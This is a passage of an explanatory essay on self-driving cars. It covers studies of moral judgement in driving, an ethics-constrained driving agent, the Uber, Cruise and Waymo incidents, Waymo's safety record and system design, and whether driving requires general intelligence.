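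In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 457 professional ethicists. In one scene, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school when a traffic light turns yellow. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. About half read the scenes, and the others watched them as computer-generated videos. Both groups rated the moral acceptability of the driver's action from 1 to 10. The table shows how much each factor raised the average rating.

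| Difference between scenes | Written version | Video version |
|---|---|---|
| Good rather than bad character | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Obeying rather than breaking a traffic rule | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| No collision rather than a collision | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Ethicists who read the scenes rated drivers who broke the rules more highly than those who obeyed them, and a crash made little difference to the ratings of ethicists who watched the videos. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for the first result. It also fails to replicate an earlier study of philosophers, publicised by NC State (2025), which used the same written scenes and supported all three parts of the model.

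The format affected people much as it affected the vision-language models whose answers depended less on the number of deaths when they were given a picture. Those results are still evidence against the models, but weaker evidence if trained ethicists also overlook a crash in a video.

In a second experiment, 146 students watched five kinds of scene on a 360-degree screen. Good character raised their personal ratings by 3.3 points, obeying the rules by 0.9 and avoiding a collision by 0.7. Character again had the largest effect, but the characters were extreme, including an abusive parent and someone who was violent towards a stray dog.

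All of these drivers were human, and it isn't clear what the results imply for a self-driving car. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car could show good character by braking gently and being courteous at intersections. But a car's character would be little more than a pattern of deeds, and the students cared much less about deeds. The researchers also found no clear sign that the ethicists' preferred moral theories changed how they judged the scenes, and see this as encouraging for anyone who wants to program shared judgements into cars. It is a little encouraging, but agreeing that an abusive parent is worse than a caring one doesn't settle how fast a car should approach a crossing.

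### Overtaking a cyclist

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) uses a case in which nobody is at fault. A passenger on the way to an important meeting is stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's normal speed. The opposite lane is empty, but the car is not allowed to cross the solid double yellow lines to reach it. If the car would otherwise travel at 50 km/h, the passenger loses 72 seconds for every kilometre spent behind the cyclist.

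The researchers interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, about this case and planning manoeuvres in general. They sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, at levels ranging from moral principles down to braking and steering. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about traffic law. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car may break a rule within limits if following it strictly would undermine something more important and the car can justify the breach.

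Regulators would probably find this harder to accept than the experts did. A company that programs its cars to cross a double yellow line to pass a slow cyclist makes an exception for every road where that happens, not just a single exception as a human driver would. The double lines may also mark a bend or a hidden entrance, so an opposite lane that looks empty isn't always safe. If the exception is a good one, it would be better to write it into the law so that everyone can see its limits.

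Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, put a similar manoeuvre into a simulator. They trained an agent called EthicAR by trial and error on 1,300 real traffic scenes from a public Waymo dataset. EthicAR repeatedly chooses a target speed, a position across the road and how far ahead to plan. Its task is to find a policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

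where *J* is the expected total reward for driving well, *D* is the expected total ethical cost and η is a limit on that cost. In principle, EthicAR can't make up for exceeding the limit by arriving sooner. The ethical cost comes from the Munich planner and gives equal weight to average risk, inequality and the worst possible harm. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the agent practised on them more often than they occurred.

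The reward also reflects moral choices. An agent loses 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for leaving the road. Without the separate ethical cost, these penalties would give it no reason to drive into a ditch rather than hit a pedestrian.

Li and Okhrin tested the agents in 75 scenes they hadn't trained on. They compared EthicAR with a standard agent that had no ethical cost, and with a selfish version of EthicAR that counted only risk to the car itself. With the strictest limit, 0.6, the average risks were:

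| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The ethical version lowered the risk to others by 82 per cent compared with the standard agent, but the selfish version achieved about nine tenths of that reduction. Most collisions endanger both sides, so a car that avoids them to protect itself also protects other people. Li and Okhrin conclude that ethical driving also benefits the car. That was true with limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but with a limit of 1.0 the selfish version faced less risk than the ethical one, 0.025 compared with 0.031.

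A car that put its occupants' safety first should do worst around pedestrians, because hitting one barely harms the people inside. These averages combine pedestrians and cyclists with people in vehicles, so they can't show whether this happened.

In one test scene, a cyclist rode ahead of the car on a narrow two-way road while heavy traffic filled the opposite lane. The standard agent and two agents that lacked part of EthicAR's design moved sideways and tried to overtake, leaving an uncomfortably small gap. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist and kept the risk to others at about 0.1. In another scene, a car turned onto the main road without yielding, and the standard agent hit it. EthicAR had the right of way but slowed down and let the other car in.

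Staying behind the cyclist was surely right, but one scene doesn't show why EthicAR did it. In Suryana and colleagues' example the opposite lane is empty, which is a good reason for a driver to overtake. Running the same scene with and without oncoming traffic would show whether EthicAR's choice depends on that traffic or whether it tends not to overtake in either case.

The simulator also gave every agent the exact positions of nearby road users. To calculate the ethical cost, Li and Okhrin predicted the paths of pedestrians and cyclists by adding random errors to the paths they actually took. A car on the road doesn't have this information, and several of the best-known failures began when a car misread what was in front of it.

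### What went wrong in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018 had more than enough time to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 m away and travelling at about 43 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

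With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was likely. It then did nothing for one second, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. At the start of that second the pedestrian was about 23 m away, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 43 mph if it brakes at 8 m/s². Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The company relied on the woman in the driver's seat to intervene, and she was looking at her phone. The investigators gave her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

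The software needed better perception and prediction. It couldn't keep track of a woman walking across the road, and a better way of weighing lives wouldn't have fixed that. But the one-second delay was a moral decision of the kind Himmelreich describes, because it made people in the road somewhat less safe in order to reduce unnecessary stops. It also shows that comfort and safety, both on De Freitas and colleagues' list, can conflict. Uber could have avoided the conflict by fixing the false alarms before testing on public roads.

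On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 m. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

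Pulling over is a sensible rule after most minor collisions, because a stopped car can cause another crash. Here the car applied the rule after misidentifying what it had hit. Better perception would have prevented the dragging, but so would a more cautious rule. Suppose dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000. The designers could have worked this out beforehand. After the crash, Cruise changed its software so that its cars would stay put in similar cases.

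Cruise's worst moral failure was misleading regulators about the crash. Three weeks after it happened, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report that didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

Waymo's failures around school buses are even simpler. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, including one in which a student was still in the road. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars that December. The district said some violations came after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem.

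The law had settled what the cars should do, so they didn't need to reason about it, only to recognise a stopped bus and wait until it was safe to go. Waymo faced the harder moral question of whether to keep its cars away from school buses until the fix worked. The district asked it to stop driving while students were getting on and off, and Waymo declined. The district had the better case, because the violations continued after the first fix.

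Waymo's figures for the child its car hit in Santa Monica in January 2026 show why Himmelreich's question about speed matters. The car slowed from about 17 mph to just under 6 mph before the impact, so the same braking over the same distance would have fully stopped a car that started at

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}$$

A car driving 1 mph slower would take less than two seconds longer to cover 200 m of road outside a school. This is easy to say in hindsight, and a slower car would have been somewhere else when the child stepped out. But over thousands of school mornings, the lower speed would prevent some collisions and make others milder. Waymo can choose that speed without its cars having to reason about ethics.

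### What a car does when it has no good option

None of these cars had to choose whom to hit. That supports Himmelreich, but it also means we can't tell from their record what they would do if they had to. Everyday tests have the same limitation. If one path is safe for everyone, a car that values its passengers ten times as much as pedestrians will take it, just as a car that values everyone equally will, so even a thousand such scenes wouldn't distinguish the two.

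Ordinary driving reveals some of a car's priorities. A car that squeezes past a cyclist to save its passenger ten seconds puts the cyclist at risk for a small gain in time. But this behaviour may not predict what the car does in an emergency. The Munich planner, for example, drops comfort and progress from its calculations once every path exceeds its risk limit. A test of everyday scenes might never trigger that change.

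The problem is worse for software that learns from experience, because as an agent gets better at avoiding danger, it gets less practice at situations where danger is unavoidable. EthicAR's extra practice on risky moments helps, but only for the kinds of danger that occur in its training scenes.

Regulators have little reason not to test forced choices in simulation, which is cheap and hurts nobody. A useful test would let the car brake, give it imperfect information, and record how much risk it puts on each person over thousands of runs. It should also include emergencies that aren't dilemmas, such as a person trapped under the car, which an ordinary driving test would also miss. But a good result in simulation shouldn't make up for passing a stopped school bus, which the cars in Austin did 19 times in a few months.

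## Whether safe driving requires general intelligence

The cars in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin misread situations that most people would have understood at once. Cruise and Waymo responded by changing their software, on the assumption that a car can become safe by learning more about driving. But some critics think a car can't cope with everything that happens on a street unless it understands the world about as broadly as a person does.

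### The argument from the long tail

Computer scientists informally call a problem *AI-complete* if a machine would need general intelligence to solve it. They took the name from complexity theory, where an NP-complete problem is one to which you can reduce every other problem in a large class called NP, so a fast method for solving it would solve them all. Similarly, a machine that could solve an AI-complete problem could supposedly do anything else that people do by thinking. Nobody has proved anything like this about driving. The case for it is an argument about the long tail:

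1. There are too many kinds of rare situation on the roads for anyone to list in advance.
2. Software that learns from examples is reliable only in situations similar to those examples.
3. A safe car has to handle the other situations too.
4. Only a broad understanding of the world would allow it to.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) defends the first two steps in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*. In one of his examples, a person who has hardly ever seen a parade can tell that the street is full of people and wait, but a car's software may misinterpret a crowd that doesn't fit what it has learned about individual pedestrians. Marcus was writing just after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run driverless taxis across San Francisco at all hours, and within days of that decision a car got stuck in wet concrete. He concluded that cars depend too much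 on data and not enough on reasoning. This claim is weaker than saying that they need general intelligence, since a machine might reason well about roads and nothing else.

In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, the pseudonymous writer kraemahz asked whether full self-driving requires artificial general intelligence (AGI). kraemahz accepted that cars like Waymo's could operate in constrained urban areas, but thought that on unrestricted roads a car would also have to predict how other people would behave towards it. They might box it in, throw paint at its cameras or pretend to be road workers to steal its cargo. In kraemahz's view, a car that only followed rules would be much worse than a human driver at avoiding delay and damage.

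A driving situation can be new even when everything in it is familiar. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the engineer Phil Koopman describes two scenes that each contain a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a woman is resting her hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, so the car should stop, let her cross if she wants to, and drive on. In the other, a construction worker is holding up the sign, so the car should wait until he turns it round. Software trained on thousands of people, poles and stop signs could still confuse the two scenes.

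A simple model shows why collecting more examples helps only slowly. Suppose there are a million kinds of rare situation, and each comes up once in a billion miles. (These numbers are invented.) After *N* miles, the share of kinds that a fleet has never met is about

$$e^{-N/1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

After 271 million miles, the fleet would meet a rare situation every 1,000 miles on average, and 76 per cent of these would be of a kind it had never met before. Even after a billion miles, 37 per cent of the kinds would still be new to it.

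The first three steps are therefore plausible. The fourth is much weaker, because a driver can often get through a situation safely without understanding it. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog. He worked this out only after he had slowed down, and slowing down was what kept the dog safe. (Noticing that a dog's posture is odd may itself take some general knowledge, though.)

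One person who replied to kraemahz observed that a car only has to make the kinds of decision that people make in a few seconds, which leaves out much of what general intelligence can do. Another doubted that people handle kraemahz's examples well either, and asked what you would do if someone stood in front of your car to delay you. Most drivers would wait, as a self-driving car would.

Koopman's definition of an edge case also limits what the long tail can prove. He counts anything that the training data under-represents, and says that a car that makes a mistake without an equipment fault has by definition met an edge case. Since edge cases cause such mistakes by definition, the fact that they do isn't evidence that avoiding the mistakes takes general intelligence.

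### Brooks's lower bound

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that a self-driving car doesn't need human-level general intelligence, but that a machine with such intelligence ought to be able to drive. By this argument, human-level general intelligence can't arrive before self-driving cars do.

Brooks claimed only that general intelligence is at least as hard as driving. That doesn't imply that driving is AI-complete, which would mean it is at least as hard as general intelligence. When readers took him to mean that a lack of general intelligence was holding back self-driving cars, he replied that he hadn't said so. He was "not so sure" whether a level 5 car, one able to drive anywhere, would need general intelligence.

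Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, had said that driverless cars would spread slowly over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this as an estimate for level 5 and used the lower bound to forecast that general intelligence would arrive no earlier than about 2049.

The reasoning behind this forecast is incomplete, because an estimate for driving limits the date of general intelligence only if whoever made it allowed for general intelligence arriving first. If someone built a general intelligence in 2035, it could presumably drive, and Urmson's estimate would turn out to be too long. Brooks also assumed that any general intelligence could drive, but a machine could understand almost everything about a street and still respond too slowly.

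Brooks's near-term predictions have a mixed record. In May 2019 he wrote that every self-driving vehicle on public roads still had a safety person on board. Elon Musk had just predicted that the next year Tesla would have a million cars on the road that could drive without anyone paying attention. Brooks correctly predicted that Tesla would have no driverless taxis by the end of 2020.

But he also doubted that autonomous cars would be on the roads within the next few years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that the service covered 11 American cities by July 2026. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California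 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California that September.

Brooks expected early services to cover limited areas and use cars that could stop whenever they could not handle a situation, which roughly describes Waymo's service. He also expected self-driving cars to need changes to the roads, but Waymo has largely avoided this by using detailed maps and better sensors. It is too early to judge his longer-term forecast because level 5 cars do not yet exist.

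### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

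Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent rarer than for human drivers, and those that injured cyclists were 86 per cent rarer.

The figures for Waymo come from its crash reports to NHTSA, which include crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these human figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32 per cent of them to the police. Without this second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

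The figure for serious injuries implies that Waymo had only about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent, which is large even at the low end.

Nobody can yet say the same about deaths. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that the company might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. Waymo now gives about seven times as many rides in California alone, but still says it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS summary, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash once every 45 million miles off the freeways. At that rate, they would have been in only about six fatal crashes over the distance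 Waymo has driven, so chance could easily hide a moderate difference.

One common objection to the comparison is that Waymo produced it. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the figures but quotes an analyst who said that they would be "more credible" from someone else and that nobody else had taken on the work.

*Rise of the machines* provides a partly independent check on Waymo's safety figures. Its three researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to the reduction Waymo itself had reported. The study relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions,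 but Waymo's researchers didn't choose which crashes to count.

The independent results are less uniform than the company's. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. The researchers also counted three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had. That is far too few to contradict Waymo's figure for cyclists, which is based on several times the mileage and counts only injuries.

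Some of the advantage comes from how and where the cars operate. Nearly half of the 64 crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the point about empty cars for injuries of any severity, but it doesn't address the slower roads.

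The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A machine can beat that average partly by paying attention all the time, which takes no general intelligence. Waymo's record therefore shows that, on these roads, a car can injure far fewer people than the average driver without needing to understand streets better than an alert person does.

The record also bears on the fourth step of the argument from the long tail. In the invented model, which has a million kinds of rare situation, Waymo's fleet would have encountered about 237,000 of them at least once. If the real tail resembles the model, the cars get through nearly all their first encounters without seriously hurting anyone.

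### Fast and slow models in Waymo's cars

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system with three main parts and a separate check:

- **The sensor fusion encoder** combines data from cameras, lidar and radar to locate objects quickly and precisely.
- **The driving vision-language model** uses camera images to work out what is going on in the scene as a whole. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and then on its own driving data.
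- **The world decoder** takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.
- **The validation layer** checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane next to it may be clear, so a system that looked only for obstacles could drive past. The vision-language model can signal that the scene is dangerous and prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Its driving data may not include a burning car, but Gemini's training includes a great deal about fire.

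In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explained that this model doesn't drive the car by itself because vision-language models are "too slow for real-time control" and don't judge space well enough on their own. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* adds that models like Gemini can take a long and unpredictable time to respond because they produce their answers piece by piece, and that they sometimes overlook objects or report ones that aren't there. The fast encoder has to detect a child who runs out from behind a parked car, while the slower model is more useful when a police officer is directing traffic round a crash.

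The validation layer checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block one that risks a collision. It addresses a different problem from the vision-language model, because a path can be legal and clear of obstacles and still be a mistake. The car that got stuck in wet concrete, for example, may have had nothing in its way. The layer will also miss some dangers if the description of the scene it relies on is wrong. Waymo doesn't say how much of the layer's information comes from the same sensors and networks as the rest of the system.

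Waymo accepts the first step of the argument from the long tail and says that it is impossible to find every edge case. It looks for as many as it can in simulations where the other traffic reacts to the car. A second AI system, called the Critic, reviews drives and simulations for bad behaviour that engineers can then correct. But retraining doesn't always work, as the repeated problems with school buses in Austin showed.

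Waymo rivals such as Tesla and Wayve use a simpler design, in which end-to-end networks turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says purely end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo benefits if regulators believe this, since its competitors would need years to catch up, and Axios points out that better AI could still prove the claim wrong. The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because Waymo trains the main parts of its own system together, using errors in the final path to correct the encoder and the vision-language model.

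The AI-complete argument gets some support from Waymo's use of a general-purpose vision-language model for scenes that driving data didn't cover. Broad knowledge clearly helps with rare situations. But Waymo had been carrying the public in driverless cars for about three years when Google released Gemini in December 2023, so a limited service didn't depend on Gemini.

### Writing out reasons before choosing a path

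The chipmaker NVIDIA has tried to make a vision-language model fast enough to plan the car's path itself. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes images from several cameras, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then generates a path for about the next six seconds.

The explanations follow a format that NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, in which each one must connect something visible in the scene to a definite driving decision. Earlier datasets often contained vague advice, such as to be cautious, or irrelevant causes, such as sunny weather. Some also mentioned events that hadn't happened yet, because the people or software writing the explanations had seen the whole video. NVIDIA's format rules these out. After the model had learned from examples, the researchers trained it further with rewards for good explanations and for paths that matched them.

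On difficult cases, the model, which wrote out its reasons, planned paths up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only paths. In simulations where the car's actions affected what happened next, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. The reward training improved the quality of the model's explanations by 45 per cent and their consistency with the car's actions by 37 per cent.

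The figures for leaving the road and for close encounters are the most relevant to safety, though they come from simulation. The 45 per cent is harder to interpret because another AI model did the grading. An explanation can also match a decision without having produced it, as with language models' answers to dilemmas, but the part of Alpamayo that draws the path at least receives the explanation as an input.

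In road tests, Alpamayo-R1 responded in 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough to be useful in an emergency. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 m in that time. This is consistent with Waymo's statement that such models are too slow, because Waymo was referring to vision-language models on their own. Alpamayo-R1 is fairly small, with versions from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Its explanations are short, and a faster specialised component draws the path.

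The need to react quickly still limits how large a model a car can use. In 2026, NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced a version of Alpamayo with 32 billion parameters and suggested using it offline to train smaller models that run in the car. Waymo does much the same with its own large models. Some of the larger model's knowledge reaches the car this way, but the car can't use the larger model to interpret something new in the half second before a collision.

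### Remote human helpers

A Waymo car that can't interpret a scene can request help from remote staff, who look at its camera and sensor data and answer its questions. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, testified to the US Senate that these people give the car "an input" while the car stays in charge of driving (Yoshida, *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*). The newsletter Changing Lanes compares them to air traffic controllers, because they don't steer and the car decides whether to accept their advice.

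Koopman thinks this understates the role of remote assistants. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he and the journalist Junko Yoshida point out that assistants help decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus or whether a traffic light is red. Those decisions are part of driving, even if the assistant doesn't steer. The comparison with air traffic control supports him, since controllers don't steer aircraft either, but their mistakes can cause collisions.

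In one of the Austin cases, on 12 January 2026, a robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus with its red lights and stop signs showing. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, lists this as an incident that a remote assistant triggered, and identifies the question as whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. Three human drivers also passed the bus. The car's uncertainty was useful because it concerned the right question, but asking a person didn't produce safe driving.

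According to Koopman, the arrangement works only if the car detects that it needs help, the helper understands the scene, there is enough time and control to fix the problem, and the helper rarely makes mistakes. Detecting the need for help is probably the hardest of these, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If the software misidentifies wet concrete as an ordinary road, for example, nothing prompts it to call for help.

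A fleet can also need more help than its staff can give. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question every two hours and each answer takes a minute. About eight helpers are then busy at any moment, so 15 would usually be enough. If something makes every car ask a question every ten minutes, 100 questions arrive each minute and the queue grows quickly. (These numbers are invented, too.)

In December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to traffic lights across a third of the city. Slotkin (2026) writes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that Waymo's cars treated dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from staff, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing and blocked intersections. The fleet still crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, and nobody was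 hurt. In another emergency, though, a stopped car could block an ambulance.

Waymo's crash figures therefore describe the cars and their helpers together. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that people should judge the combination. That is the right approach for safety, but it doesn't show how much general understanding the car itself needs. To find out, one would have to know how often cars request help and what they would have done if nobody had answered.

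But the helpers can't account for the whole record. Koopman estimates that a person may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, so a remote helper can't brake in time for a child who has just stepped into the road. The car has to avoid most sudden collisions on its own, and people don't use much general intelligence either when they have half a second to react. Remote help matters most in slower situations, such as a blocked street or an officer's hand signals, where the car can wait for an answer. Waymo also uses its vision-language model for these situations, so better models may gradually replace some of the helpers. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), doesn't expect models to replace all the helpers this decade.

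### From a service area to driving anywhere

Waymo has shown that a car without general intelligence can carry the public as safely as the average human driver, at least in mapped cities with little snow, mostly away from freeways, and with people available to help. The AI-complete argument therefore fails for this kind of service, unless the remote staff supply the missing intelligence in the cases that matter most. They are too slow to do so in sudden emergencies.

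Expanding the area where driverless cars operate brings new kinds of mistakes. Waymo had to recall almost 3,900 cars for driving into freeway construction zones, according to TechSpot. *Rise of the machines* says its results may not apply to places where Waymo hasn't yet driven or to other companies. Remote help also needs a working connection, which a car may not have on a mountain road or after an earthquake. Marcus described ten driverless cars that stopped in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre.

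A car might still be safer overall even if it were much worse than people in strange situations. kraemahz asked whether better driving in normal traffic could make up for this. Let *q* be the share of human drivers' serious crashes that happen in rare situations, *a* the car's crash rate in ordinary traffic divided by the human rate, and *b* the same ratio in rare situations. The car's overall rate, compared with human drivers, is

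$$R = (1 - q)\,a + q\,b$$

Suppose *q* is 5 per cent and the car has a fifth as many crashes as human drivers in ordinary traffic. If it has ten times as many in rare situations, *R* is 0.19 + 0.50 = 0.69, so it has 31 per cent fewer serious crashes overall. It would lose this advantage only if it had more than about 16 times as many crashes as human drivers in rare situations.

Nobody has measured *q*, and it is probably higher in places with floods, ice or unmarked roads. People may also reject a car that kills someone in a way any human driver would have avoided, even if it saves more lives elsewhere. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco helped end Uber's and Cruise's programmes. But if the aim is fewer injuries, a car doesn't have to match human understanding in every situation, including rare moral dilemmas.

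Whether driving anywhere requires general intelligence is still an open question. A level 5 car whose software could do nothing except drive would refute the claim that driving is AI-complete. The absence of such a car doesn't confirm the claim, because companies may find it cheaper to map another city and hire a few more helpers than to make a car that needs neither. A service that grew this way could eventually cover most of the trips people make.

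## Whether handling rare dilemmas is evidence of general intelligence

Brooks argued that any machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive. It is tempting to make the reverse inference about moral dilemmas: if a machine can resolve cases so unusual that hardly anyone has faced them, it must be intelligent in a general way. The argument goes like this:

1. Rare dilemmas are too unusual for a system to have memorised the answers.
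2. Without a memorised answer, a system can resolve them only by using broad knowledge and judgement.
3. A system with such broad knowledge and judgement is generally intelligent.
4. Therefore, a system that resolves rare dilemmas is generally intelligent.

Whether this is a good argument depends partly on what general intelligence is, and researchers don't agree about that.

### What each definition would count as evidence

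The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They concluded from many earlier definitions that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

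A simulator of road dilemmas would take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so its weight would be less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Going from total failure to a perfect record in that simulator would barely change Υ, which depends far more on how well the agent does elsewhere. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

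A high Υ wouldn't be much evidence of how well an agent handles dilemmas either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses the same measure, points out that two agents with similar scores can have very different strengths.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the developers built in, how much the system practised and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Suppose two systems with similar built-in knowledge each handle 90 out of 100 dilemmas well, but the first practised on a million examples and the second on ten. By Chollet's definition, the second is much more intelligent, even though they are equally skilled.

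Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn many new skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. But a chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers worked out how it should play. The same is true of a car that brakes in a dilemma because its engineers spent months deciding that it should.

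Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A system with local generalisation can handle new examples of a familiar task. One with broad generalisation can handle situations its makers didn't foresee, but only within one field. One with extreme generalisation can take on entirely new tasks. Chollet places a level 5 car in the broad category and reserves the term "general intelligence" for extreme generalisation.

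In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rate performance and generality separately. A "competent" AGI must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They expect a level 5 self-driving car to be narrow AI but to reach one of their top two performance levels, which also include Deep Blue and the protein-folding program AlphaFold. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have criticised this scheme for treating systems as either narrow or general, and propose five levels of generality instead. On their scale, a system that handled dilemmas in hospitals, families and traffic would presumably rate as more general than one that handled them only in traffic.

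Morris and colleagues look at what a system can do rather than how it does it, so on their account moral competence matters only as far as it improves performance.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests of human intelligence and gives equal weight to ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed. Moral judgement is not one of the ten, but some of what it requires is covered under other abilities, such as common sense under general knowledge and understanding other people's minds under reasoning. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent overall, with 7 out of 10 points for reasoning, 3 for speed and none for storing long-term memories. Those scores are more than a year old, but they show how uneven a system's abilities can be. *Definitional alignment before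 capability alignment* (2026) points out that an uneven system doesn't qualify as AGI under this kind of definition, which requires it to match people across the whole range.

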